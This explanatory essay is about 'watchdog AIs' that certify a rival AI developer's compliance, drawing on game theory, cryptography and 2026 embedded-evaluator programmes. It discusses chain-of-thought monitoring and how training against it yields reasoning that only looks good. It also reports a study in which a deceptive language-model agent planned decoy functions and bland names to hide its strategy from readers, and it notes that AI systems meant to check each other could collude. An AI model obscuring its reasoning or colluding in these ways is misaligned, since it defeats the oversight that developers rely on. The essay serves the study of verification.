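# Watchdog AIs: certifying an AI developer's compliance to a rival that does not trust it

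## What a watchdog AI is and why rivals might want one

A watchdog AI is an AI process that two rivals accept as an inspector. It reads private material that neither side would show the other, checks it against a rule they have agreed on, and releases only a verdict. The rivals could be companies, states, or AI agents acting for either. As of late 2026, no rival AI developers have announced a complete system of this kind. Some of the parts are already used in other settings, while others have only been described in blog posts.

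Two companies, Developer A and Developer B, train large language models. These models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that a model might misbehave. This works only while the text reflects what the model actually does. If a developer penalises bad-looking reasoning in training, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good without otherwise changing its behaviour. So A and B agree that neither will train its models against their chains of thought. Each would accept this rule if it could be sure that the other was following it.

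Neither company can be sure the other is complying. A breach would happen inside a training run on B's own machines, and the finished model might not clearly show it. A could ask to see B's training code, but that code is among the most valuable things B owns, and A is the last company B would show it to. They could send in a human inspector instead, but the inspector would remember what they read and may be working for A next year.

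### Why a promise is not enough

The table gives each developer's payoff under the agreement. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B complies, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. The 5 stands for whatever a lone cheater gains, perhaps a model that looks better behaved to customers and reaches them sooner. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. A does better by cheating either way, and the same is true for B, so both cheat and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both complied. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cheating is its only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only its own choice.

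*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a formal test for social dilemmas of this sort. R is the payoff for mutual compliance, P for mutual cheating, T for the lone cheater and S for the victim. Mutual compliance must be better than mutual cheating (R > P, here 3 > 1), better than being the victim (R > S, 3 > 0), and better than an even chance of being cheater or victim (2R > T + S, 6 > 5). The test also requires either greed (T − R > 0) or fear (P − S > 0), and A and B have both, at 2 and 1 respectively.

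Whether reassurance is enough depends on whether greed or fear drives the developers to cheat. If lone cheating paid only 2, greed would fall to −1 while fear stayed at 1, and the game would become a Stag Hunt. A would then want to comply as long as B did, so reassurance alone would be enough. With the payoffs in the table, a developer that knows its rival is complying still earns more by cheating, so the watchdog's verdict must also have consequences.

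Suppose the agreement covers a long series of training runs, and each developer complies only as long as inspections find no breach by the other. A developer that cheats once collects 5 instead of 3. If the inspection catches the breach before the next round, the cheater gets 1 instead of 3 in each later round. The first of these rounds cancels the gain of 2, and each further round leaves it another 2 behind. Without an inspection the arrangement fails, because A cannot respond to a breach it never sees. The watchdog reveals the breach, but the developers have to impose the consequence themselves. Detection and consequence together come close to a binding promise in the strategic sense, where a party has made it impossible or too damaging to itself to act otherwise.

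Anything that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Clifton's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but only if the other sees it happen. Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* also lists more efficient threats as an effect of credible commitment. A watchdog is harder to abuse this way than general transparency, because it checks only a rule that both sides have signed. But a rival strong enough to dictate the rule could still use a watchdog to check compliance with an unfair bargain.

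### The four parts, and what a watchdog is not

A watchdog needs a rule, evidence, a sealed inspection and a verdict. In the running example, the rule roughly forbids rewarding or punishing a model during training for the content of its chain of thought. Developer B, which is being inspected, hands over its training code, settings and logs as evidence. The watchdog reads them in a sealed setting, so that the material can't leave and neither company can interfere. It gives its verdict to developer A, which is relying on the inspection, in a format the two companies agreed on beforehand, such as yes, no or unsure. The companies then swap roles.

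The verdict must be limited to one of three answers because a written report could leak B's secrets in its explanations. A single choice among three answers carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues for using a machine because people who inspect a sensitive site can later recall what they saw there. Programmers can write code that retains and transmits only what the job requires, and every party can read all of that code before it runs. Harack points to a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic, in which the participants inspected code together and then ran it against private data from more than one organisation.

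Harack's argument is about ordinary code, which would struggle to check A and B's rule. A program can easily check that two files match, but it can't easily tell whether a grading step somewhere in a large codebase takes the chain of thought into account when it scores an answer. That requires something that can read unfamiliar code and judge what it does, which is why the inspector would be a language model. Using one loses part of Harack's guarantee, because nobody can read through a large neural network and prove its judgement correct. The guarantee that the inspector forgets what it saw still holds, because both sides can examine the ordinary code around the model, which controls what the model stores and what gets out.

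Developers already run monitors, automated systems that watch their models and flag bad behaviour. A developer can retune or ignore its own monitor, and a rival learns nothing from it. The watchdog may use much the same software, but B cannot alter it alone, and A receives the result.

Human auditors do report to outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for third parties to verify developers' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. It sorts these audits into four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and the paper places the best current practice at level one. At level four, auditors can rule out material deception by the company, but levels three and four are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An insurer or a customer might settle for level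 two, but a rival that half expects to be deceived wants something close to level four. A watchdog that satisfied such a rival would have to give more assurance than any audit now available.

Mediators also propose terms. A trusted machine could do that too, as in an example Clifton builds on work by Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth d to each. The first would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost each side c. Fighting therefore gives them pd − c and (1 − p)d − c on average. If both trust the same war simulator, they can instead give the territory to the winner of a single simulated war. Their expected payoffs are then pd and (1 − p)d, so each saves c. The simulator decides who gets the territory, whereas A and B have already agreed on terms and need only to know whether the other side is keeping them.

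### The technical vocabulary

A and B guard their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a neural network, more closely than anything else. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The scaffold is the ordinary code around a model that gives it prompts, tools and memory. A watchdog has weights, which supply its judgement, and a scaffold, which picks the next file for it to read and reduces its output to one of the permitted answers.

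A hash commitment guards against B altering its files before the inspection. B runs a file through a public mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, and gives A the fingerprint on the day the training run ends. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the file, but if B later changes even one character, the file that reaches the watchdog will no longer match it. This method doesn't detect a log that was false from the start, or a second training run whose files B never fingerprinted.

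An enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. The hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement that identifies the exact program running inside. A can then check remotely that B's machine is running the watchdog they agreed on, and not a lookalike that always answers yes. Harack calls this technology by its industry name, confidential computing, and notes that recent Nvidia chips support it. The owner might still find a way past the isolation. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not count on current versions to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

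A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. B could use one to show A that a particular penalty in a fingerprinted settings file equals zero, without showing A the file. Where it applies, it removes the need to trust an inspector's judgement. But it applies only to statements that someone can write down exactly, and "we did not train against the chain of thought" is not yet one of them.

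### Where the idea comes from

People were thinking about inspection between AI systems long before language models existed. In the decision-theory discussions of the 2000s, writers often pictured advanced AIs as compact and legible, so that two agents could decide whether to trust each other by reading each other's source code or letting a third party read it. Leskelä traces this idea through Tennenholtz's 2004 work on program equilibrium (a pair of programs, each able to read the other, such that neither owner gains by switching to a different program) and Wei Dai's 2009 suggestion that such agents might ally by merging their goals. Freeman and Dai made a related proposal, in which two parties build a machine together while each watches the other.

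But AI systems produced by large-scale training turned out to be opaque, and Leskelä thinks they could stay as hard for one another to read as human brains are. Clifton had made credibility one of the main headings of the 2020 agenda, and asked how commitments would change once agents could verify parts of each other's inner workings. The agenda consists mostly of questions, while Leskelä's post comes closer to a design. It describes a central overseer that verifies commitments but doesn't punish anyone. Several agents of similar ability would build it jointly, so each could be fairly confident that no other had biased it. Leskelä argues that even agents with odd preferences about laws might accept it, because they need only believe that being able to make voluntary promises will benefit them.

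Leskelä also acknowledges that the overseer has to read the intentions of agents that may be trying to deceive it, and that nobody knows how much more capable than them it would have to be. Humans have some 86 billion neurons and still cannot fully explain the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302. Running such an overseer could cost more than the agreements it makes possible are worth. A watchdog for A and B has an easier task here, because it has to establish from records what one company did in a training run and need not predict what a mind will do next. It would not need to be far more capable than the models whose training it inspects, though it would still have to cope with people who falsify the records.

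In 2025, a proposal for "trusted capable model environments" used a language model as the third party in place of a cryptographic protocol. Other recent work proposes something similar for auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive for a company to share directly with its auditors. *Open Watchbot Transparency*, a working draft by Trestman, proposes publicly built AI agents that audit companies. In both cases the results serve auditors or the public, which would not be enough for two rivals bound by a pact.

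### The demand in 2026

Commercial and political interest in checking rivals grew sharply in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the two leading developers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his plan starts with outside evaluators who get lasting, employee-like access to each company. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. The companies would face A and B's problem on the scale of an industry, and Amodei wrote that cooperation among them "will go better with the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators". Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival OpenAI, promised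 to admit such evaluators too. Governments were less receptive at first. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Anthropic went first, in October, by giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists what stayed off limits, including customer data and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions. In November, a separate assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research showed how much redactions can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*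 (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, as Boston 25 News reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's worry about competitors is reasonable, but it means those competitors must take METR's conclusion on trust.

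OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside organisations, including METR, on tighter terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI under rules that limit its access. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that Apollo's staff may speak freely only with pre-approved employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

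The inspectors in all of these programmes are people rather than AIs, though METR uses model access from the companies. METR now has assessment work under way at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it the closest thing the two rivals have to a shared inspector. But each company chose METR for itself and set its own terms, and each can remove confidential material from what METR publishes about it.

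## Agreements between agents that can read each other's code

In the best case, A and B would need no watchdog. Each would hand its decision to a program that reads the other side's program before acting. Game theorists have studied this case for more than twenty years, and their results show what inspection can achieve when neither side hides anything.

### The program game

In the payoff table for developers A and B, each gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the program game built on this table, each developer submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's source code as text and returns one of two actions, comply or cheat, which the literature calls cooperate and defect. The two actions then determine the payoffs according to the table.

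A program equilibrium, a concept Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. U_A(p, q) and U_B(p, q) are the payoffs to A and B when A submits program p and B submits program q. The pair (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if U_A(p\*, q\*) ≥ U_A(p, q\*) for every program p that A could submit, and U_B(p\*, q\*) ≥ U_B(p\*, q) for every program q that B could submit.

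In the original game, nothing A does can affect B's choice, so A might as well cheat. In the program game, B's program reads A's program, so if A switches to a program that cheats, B's program may cheat too.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this field open-source game theory. They mean it to cover human institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws much as one program reads another's code.

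### Matching an exact copy

Tennenholtz's example is a program that compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two match character for character and defects otherwise. The table shows what A can get if B submits this program.

| A submits | B's program | A's program | A gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | cooperates | cooperates | 3 |
| A program that always cooperates | defects | cooperates | 0 |
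| A program that always defects | defects | defects | 1 |
| The same program with one extra space | defects | defects | 1 |

Neither A nor B can do better than 3, so the two copies form a program equilibrium. The developers cooperate in a single round, with no inspector and no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

The last row shows the weakness of comparing text. An extra space does not change how a program works, but it stops the two texts from matching, so both programs defect and each developer gets 1. Renaming a variable would have the same effect. A and B would have to agree on every character in advance, which is hard even for a ten-line program. Their actual training code would never match, because different people wrote it for different machines.

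Mutual cheating also remains an equilibrium, because if B submits a program that always cheats, A gets at most 1 whatever it submits. Readable code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to coordinate on it.

### Cooperating on a proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program will do, regardless of how it is written. A program's behaviour follows from its code by fixed rules, so "this program cooperates when it is given that text" is a mathematical statement that can sometimes be proved. A computer can check such a proof line by line.

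Critch and colleagues study a program called DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which considers only proofs up to length k.

```
DUPOC(k), given the other program's code:
    go through every possible proof of at most k characters
    if one of them proves "the other program cooperates with me":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

If the other program always cooperates, there is a short proof that it will cooperate. DUPOC finds the proof if k is large enough, and both programs get 3. If the other program always defects, the statement that it will cooperate is false, so a sound proof system, meaning one that proves only true statements, contains no proof of it. DUPOC's search fails, so it defects and both programs get 1.

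DUPOC cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates, and in a sound system the proof is right, so DUPOC is never exploited. If B submits DUPOC, A can therefore get at most 3, not 5. A pair of DUPOCs would be a program equilibrium if they cooperated with each other, but it is not obvious that they do.

### How Löb's theorem removes the circle

Each of the two DUPOCs cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Such a proof would apparently have to show that the second program proves that the first proves that the second proves, and so on forever. No finite proof could contain that, so both searches should run out and both programs should defect. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted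 defection.

Both programs cooperate once k is large enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true" for some statement C, it can also prove C.

Let C be the statement "the two DUPOCs cooperate with each other". If C has a proof within the length limit, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes C true. The proof system can prove this implication from the programs' code. That is all Löb's theorem requires, so C has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

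The argument behind the theorem runs as follows, leaving the length limit aside for now.

1. Construct a sentence L that reads "if this sentence has a proof, then C is true". Logicians can build such self-referring sentences by representing sentences as numbers.
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Combined with L itself, this yields a proof of C. So if L has a proof, C has a proof.
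3. The programs' code guarantees that if C has a proof, C is true. So if L has a proof, C is true.
4. But that is exactly what L states, so the system has just proved L. Since L now has a proof, C is true by step 3. The system can carry out all of this reasoning itself, which gives it a proof of C.

The endless chain never appears, because one finite sentence that refers to itself does the same work.

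This trick works only for a statement whose proof would make it true. "The two DUPOCs defect" is not such a statement, because a proof of defection triggers nothing in DUPOC's code. The mirror-image program, CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), cooperates by default and defects if it finds a proof that the other program will defect. A proof that two CUPODs defect would therefore make them defect, so the trick applies, and they defect and get 1 each. Two CUPODs do worse than two DUPOCs, even though CUPOD looks more generous and never takes advantage of a cooperator.

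### What a limit on proof length changes

Bárász and colleagues had used this kind of reasoning in 2014 for programs with unlimited time and memory, which nobody could build. Critch and colleagues use a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. It works only if the proof that the theorem supplies fits within the length limit k. The proof has to mention k, but writing out a number takes few characters (a billion has ten digits), so the proof grows far more slowly than k and fits once k is above some threshold. The theorem guarantees that this threshold exists but does not give its value.

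Below the threshold, a program falls back on its default. Critch and colleagues give the example of CUPOD facing a program that always defects. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD finds no proof, so it cooperates and is exploited. With a limit of a billion characters (around 200,000 pages), it finds the proof and defects. DUPOC errs in the safer direction, since with too small a limit it would defect even against a program that always cooperates.

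Searching every possible proof in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. But the theorem doesn't depend on the search order, so both programs can try the known proof of cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. The result also doesn't require complete certainty. In a version where each program cooperates with probability q after proving that the other cooperates with probability at least q, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98% for q = 0.99.

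DUPOC also needs the other program to be readable. If the code is too tangled for DUPOC to prove anything about it, DUPOC defects, even if the other program would have cooperated. This gives other designers a reason to write clear code.

### Running the other program instead

Instead of using proofs, a program could run the other program to see what it does. But if both do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, so neither ever returns an answer.

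One way out is to run the other program against something simple. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes a program called TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent against a program that always cooperates and then copies the opponent's action. This always finishes, but another program in the collection, OBot, exploits it. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate even with a constant defector. The program in TitForTatBot's test meets that condition, so OBot cooperates with it, and TitForTatBot then cooperates with OBot. The test correctly shows how OBot treats that one partner, but OBot defects against TitForTatBot, which would not cooperate with a constant defector. On A and B's payoffs, OBot would collect 5 and TitForTatBot 0.

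### Machine-checked results

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. They conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, and they saw an argument from symmetry, since each program looks like the other with the two actions exchanged. But the argument was incomplete because the symmetry did not extend to the proof checker that both programs use, where the actions were not exchanged.

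Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in November 2026 by specifying a proof system in which the two actions play identical roles. The system adds two symbols to ordinary arithmetic, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect". An axiom sets one of them equal to 0 and the other to 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

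Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in a match between DUPOC and CUPOD turns each program's code into the other's, so the result is the same match with the players in each other's seats. The swap also flips each player's action, so the two programs must have taken opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects. This result holds for every length limit, but only for this proof system. With A and B's payoffs, DUPOC would get 5 and CUPOD 0.

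The team also wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines, with some 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. Because Lean checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, a sceptical reader can concentrate on ten basic definitions and the existing logic library that the code builds on.

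Duclaux and colleagues also found an error by Critch and colleagues, who had defined a six-line program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". In an exercise marked "easy", Critch and colleagues asked what this program does against one that always cooperates, and wrongly answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every opponent, given a large enough limit. A proof of the sentence would make the program defect. The condition "if I cooperate" would then be false, and in logic a conditional with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, so Löb's theorem applies to it whatever the opponent does.

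The Lean code settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine are still undecided because they depend on whether one program can prove, within its own limit, that another program's search will fail. The answer depends on how long such proofs have to be, which is an open problem in logic.

### Seeing only part of the other program

Two rivals are unlikely to show each other everything, so Duclaux and colleagues also model partial transparency. Each program receives a set of probabilities over the programs it might be facing, instead of the other's code, and has a caution level, α. With α = 0.8, it cooperates only if at least 80% of the probability falls on programs that it would cooperate with if it could identify them. DUPOC loses its guarantee in this setting, because the actual opponent may be a program it would not knowingly cooperate with.

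They prove that partial transparency can be worthless. Suppose each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. Then the equilibrium outcomes in pure strategies (without randomising) are exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. A partial view of B's work therefore doesn't deter B from cheating if B can cheat without changing what A sees. Duclaux and colleagues note that black-box testing has this weakness, because a player observed only on a set of test inputs can do as it likes on all other inputs.

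Their experiments used eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, TitForTatBot, OBot and the two that always take the same action. The payoffs differ from A and B's, but the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets −1.

With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups: full, partial and no cooperation. In simulations of evolution, where programs that earn more than average become more common, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. DUPOC was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players always used it with probability at least 1/9.

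The researchers then limited what each program could learn about its opponent, using two versions of a signal. In the behavioural version, programs look alike if they take the same actions against the same opponents. In the syntactic version, they look alike if their code has a similar structure. Transparency, t, is the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so t = 0.5 means that the signal supplies 1.5 bits on average. The researchers raised t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the table gives the lowest t at which a fully cooperative equilibrium existed.

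| Caution level α | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With α = 0.8 and the behavioural signal, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection, while at t = 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations settled on defection, except in a few narrow ranges of the behavioural signal where they cycled.

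The exact figures depend on this set of eight programs and on the assumption that the undecided searches fail. If those searches succeed, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single clean threshold. The pattern is still discouraging for rivals, because programs that required more certainty had to see more, and a program that required complete certainty had to see everything. Duclaux and colleagues, however, were worried about too much cooperation, since AI systems meant to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

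### Language models as players

Researchers wrote all the programs described so far in order to prove something about them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write such programs.

Their reading test, SPARC, uses 239 strategies from a public library for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model reads a strategy's code and must predict whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to get the right answer. To stop models from guessing from names such as "Tit for Tat", they also made a masked version without comments or class names, and an obfuscated version that also replaced the remaining names with random strings. The table shows accuracy for some of the twelve models.

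| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted to reason first | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted to reason first | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, prompted to reason first | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answer only | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Accuracy did not fall much without the names, so the better models were following the logic of the code. They did worse on strategies that involve chance. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. Still, the best of them got about one strategy in eight wrong, on programs that averaged 76 lines and whose writers had no reason to disguise what the code did.

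The writing test used copies of one model, Kimi-K2. Some were told to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where that helped. Two copies each wrote a Python program, the programs played ten rounds, and the copies then saw each other's code and wrote new programs. Each experiment lasted ten of these cycles, and the researchers ran it ten times for each pairing of instructions. One game used the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs as A and B's table. In the other, players collected coins on a grid and could hurt each other by taking the wrong colour.

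The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they made much use of feints, programs designed mainly to mislead. Another language model, GPT-4o, assigned these categories, so they are approximate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. In both games the programs examined the opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards, when they could rely on how the opponent had played.

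One deceptive agent in the coin game planned to predict its opponent's next move, choose the best reply, and hide that it was doing so. In its notes, it proposed adding a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, giving bland names to the functions that predicted the move and chose the reply, and not mentioning that it looked ahead. The program it produced had no decoy, and anyone who traced the code could have found the prediction step. But the plan was meant to fool a reader who skims, and a watchdog would have to expect an inspected developer to try the same thing.

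Because cooperation that requires exact copies is fragile, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked two copies of DeepSeek-V3 to write, without coordinating, programs that cooperate with similar programs. In ten 20-round matches, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves, and on 305 of the 306 moves that followed a round of mutual cooperation. The instructions also suggested falling back on strategies such as tit-for-tat, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation came from comparing code.

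### Why rival developers cannot simply do this

DUPOC's behaviour follows from a few readable lines of code, whereas a large language model's comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to turn those into a short proof about what the model will do. Even for ordinary code, Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding questions about behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues say the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks has yet to be bridged, and hope that research into models' internal workings will help. For now, DUPOC would defect against a neural network, as it does against tangled code.

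A and B are also companies, and their compliance consists of what many people do over months of training. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions might do something similar. Each would adopt a firm policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Each side's representatives would inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, and both institutions would sign a document stating that the inspection records make cooperation predictable. This is an analogy with the theorem, and nobody has proved that it works for organisations. A company can also change its policy after signing, whereas a submitted program acts exactly as written.

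The theory also assumes that each agent runs the code it shows. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the game software passed each program's actual text to the other, so a player could write misleading code but could not show one program and run another. But B could show A a clean training script and train its model with a different one. A can't rule that out by reading the script; it needs evidence from B's machines, such as hardware attestation.

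Even if all of these problems were solved, B would still refuse to show A its training code. Showing a program is harmless when it is ten lines long and has no other use, but once A had read B's training code, B could not undo the disclosure.

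## Replacing mutual inspection with a third party

Reading a rival's code proves little unless the rival runs that code. Tim Freeman proposed a way for AI agents to prove which code they run. Suppose for now that A and B are AI agents, not companies. A announces the source code it wants B to trust, then builds a new machine to run it while B watches the construction. A then transfers everything it owns to the new machine and shuts down. B doesn't need to know what code the old A was running, because the old A no longer controls anything.

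Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, thought that checking a new AI during its construction would be much easier than proving what code an existing one runs. Dai was comparing AIs with corporations, which can trade with each other or merge. Trading involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing good deals because one side knows something the other doesn't. A merged corporation avoids some of this, but it must always make sure that its managers and staff serve its goals rather than their own. Two AIs could avoid that problem too, by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it all their assets.

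In 2009 Dai combined this idea with Freeman's. The combination changes only one step of Freeman's procedure, so that B also hands its resources to the new machine and shuts down. The machine runs code that both agreed on, so it carries out their bargain without a court to enforce it. Dai called the technique secure joint construction and acknowledged that he was assuming the necessary technology would exist.

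### The merge game

Readers who discussed Dai's proposal turned it into a game. Each player submits a joint plan, which names an action for each player, and a fallback action for itself alone. If the two plans match, both players follow the plan, and otherwise each takes its own fallback. The table uses A and B's payoffs and assumes that both name cheating as their fallback.

| A's plan | B's plan | Result | A gets | B gets |
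|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | Both comply | The plans match, so both comply | 3 | 3 |
| A cheats, B complies | Both comply | The plans differ, so both cheat | 1 | 1 |
| A cheats, B complies | A cheats, B complies | The plans match, so only A cheats | 5 | 0 |

In the first row, neither player gains by changing its submission, because a different plan would trigger the fallbacks and give that player at most 1. The last row is not an equilibrium, because B gets 0 there and could get 1 by naming any other plan.

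A player's security value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. A gets at least 1 by cheating but might get 0 by complying, so its security value is 1, and so is B's. The merge game can sustain exactly the outcomes that give each player at least its security value, including outcomes that depend on chance. For example, the joint machine could make B comply and toss a coin to decide whether A complies. On average, A would get 4 and B would get 1.5, which is more than the 1 that B gets by refusing.

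Dai conjectured that joint construction (the merge game) and mutual code-reading (the program game) make the same agreements possible, and his readers worked out an informal proof. In both games, no equilibrium gives a player less than its security value, because that player would switch to the action that guarantees it. Both games can sustain any other outcome. In the merge game, each player submits the plan together with a fallback that holds the other side to its security value. In the program game, each player submits a program that follows the plan when it meets a copy of itself and otherwise punishes the other player.

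A joint machine can toss its own coin, but the two separate programs in the program game have no shared coin. Instead, each owner can attach a secret 0 or 1 to its program. The programs add the two numbers and count an even sum as heads and an odd sum as tails. If B picks its number at random, the result is fifty-fifty whatever A picks. But if A sees B's number first, A can choose the result, so the owners must exchange programs simultaneously or use cryptography to prevent this.

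One reader objected that somebody has to transfer their resources first. If A transfers everything and B then refuses, A seems to have given up its position for nothing. Dai answered that the players can program the machine so that, if only one of them transfers, it acts exactly as that player would have acted. With the payoffs above, the machine would cheat on A's behalf, and A would be no worse off than before. A would still need to know that B's transfer was complete, with no assets held back and no helpers still loyal to the old B. Transferring bit by bit would limit the loss from treachery, but some assets, such as rights and duties towards outsiders, can't be divided.

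Another reader pointed out that players reach an agreement by bargaining, and that Dai had not explained how they would do so. The merge game sustains both the coin-toss plan, which gives A 4 and B 1.5, and mutual compliance, which gives each of them 3, so the players would still have to settle on one. Dai accepted the point and replied that he was trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining.

### A joint machine that only reports

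Companies can't shut down and hand everything over to a jointly built machine. Rival developers A and B can instead build a watchdog AI together and keep their own models, money and staff.

A watchdog is much easier to agree on than a merged machine. To merge, the two sides must settle how one machine will use everything they own from then on, whereas a watchdog needs a rule and a short list of permitted answers. A flawed watchdog would also do less damage. A party could lose everything it handed over to a flawed merged machine, while a flawed watchdog might give a wrong verdict or leak a secret, which would hurt the company but not destroy it.

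The watchdog is also weaker than a machine that holds both sides' resources. That machine carries out the plan itself, so neither side can cheat, but a watchdog can't stop a developer from cheating the day after a good verdict. With a watchdog, the problem of who goes first is only about who hands over evidence first, and the developers can deal with that by programming it to release neither verdict until it has read both sides' files.

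In the 2008 post, Dai also suggested that minds that could not merge might rewrite themselves to share one goal, if a trusted third party could check that they had really done so. Dai suspected that this would stop once only two such groups were left, because nobody else could act as the third party. Two rivals could still create a third party by building it jointly.

### What cryptography can do without a third party

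Cryptographers' standard picture of the ideal third party is a perfectly honest and discreet person. Several parties hold private data x₁, …, xₙ and want to know y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) for an agreed function F. Each gives its data to this person, who works out y, announces it and forgets everything else. Secure multi-party computation gives the parties the same result without the person. They exchange encrypted messages and learn y, but nothing about each other's data beyond what y implies.

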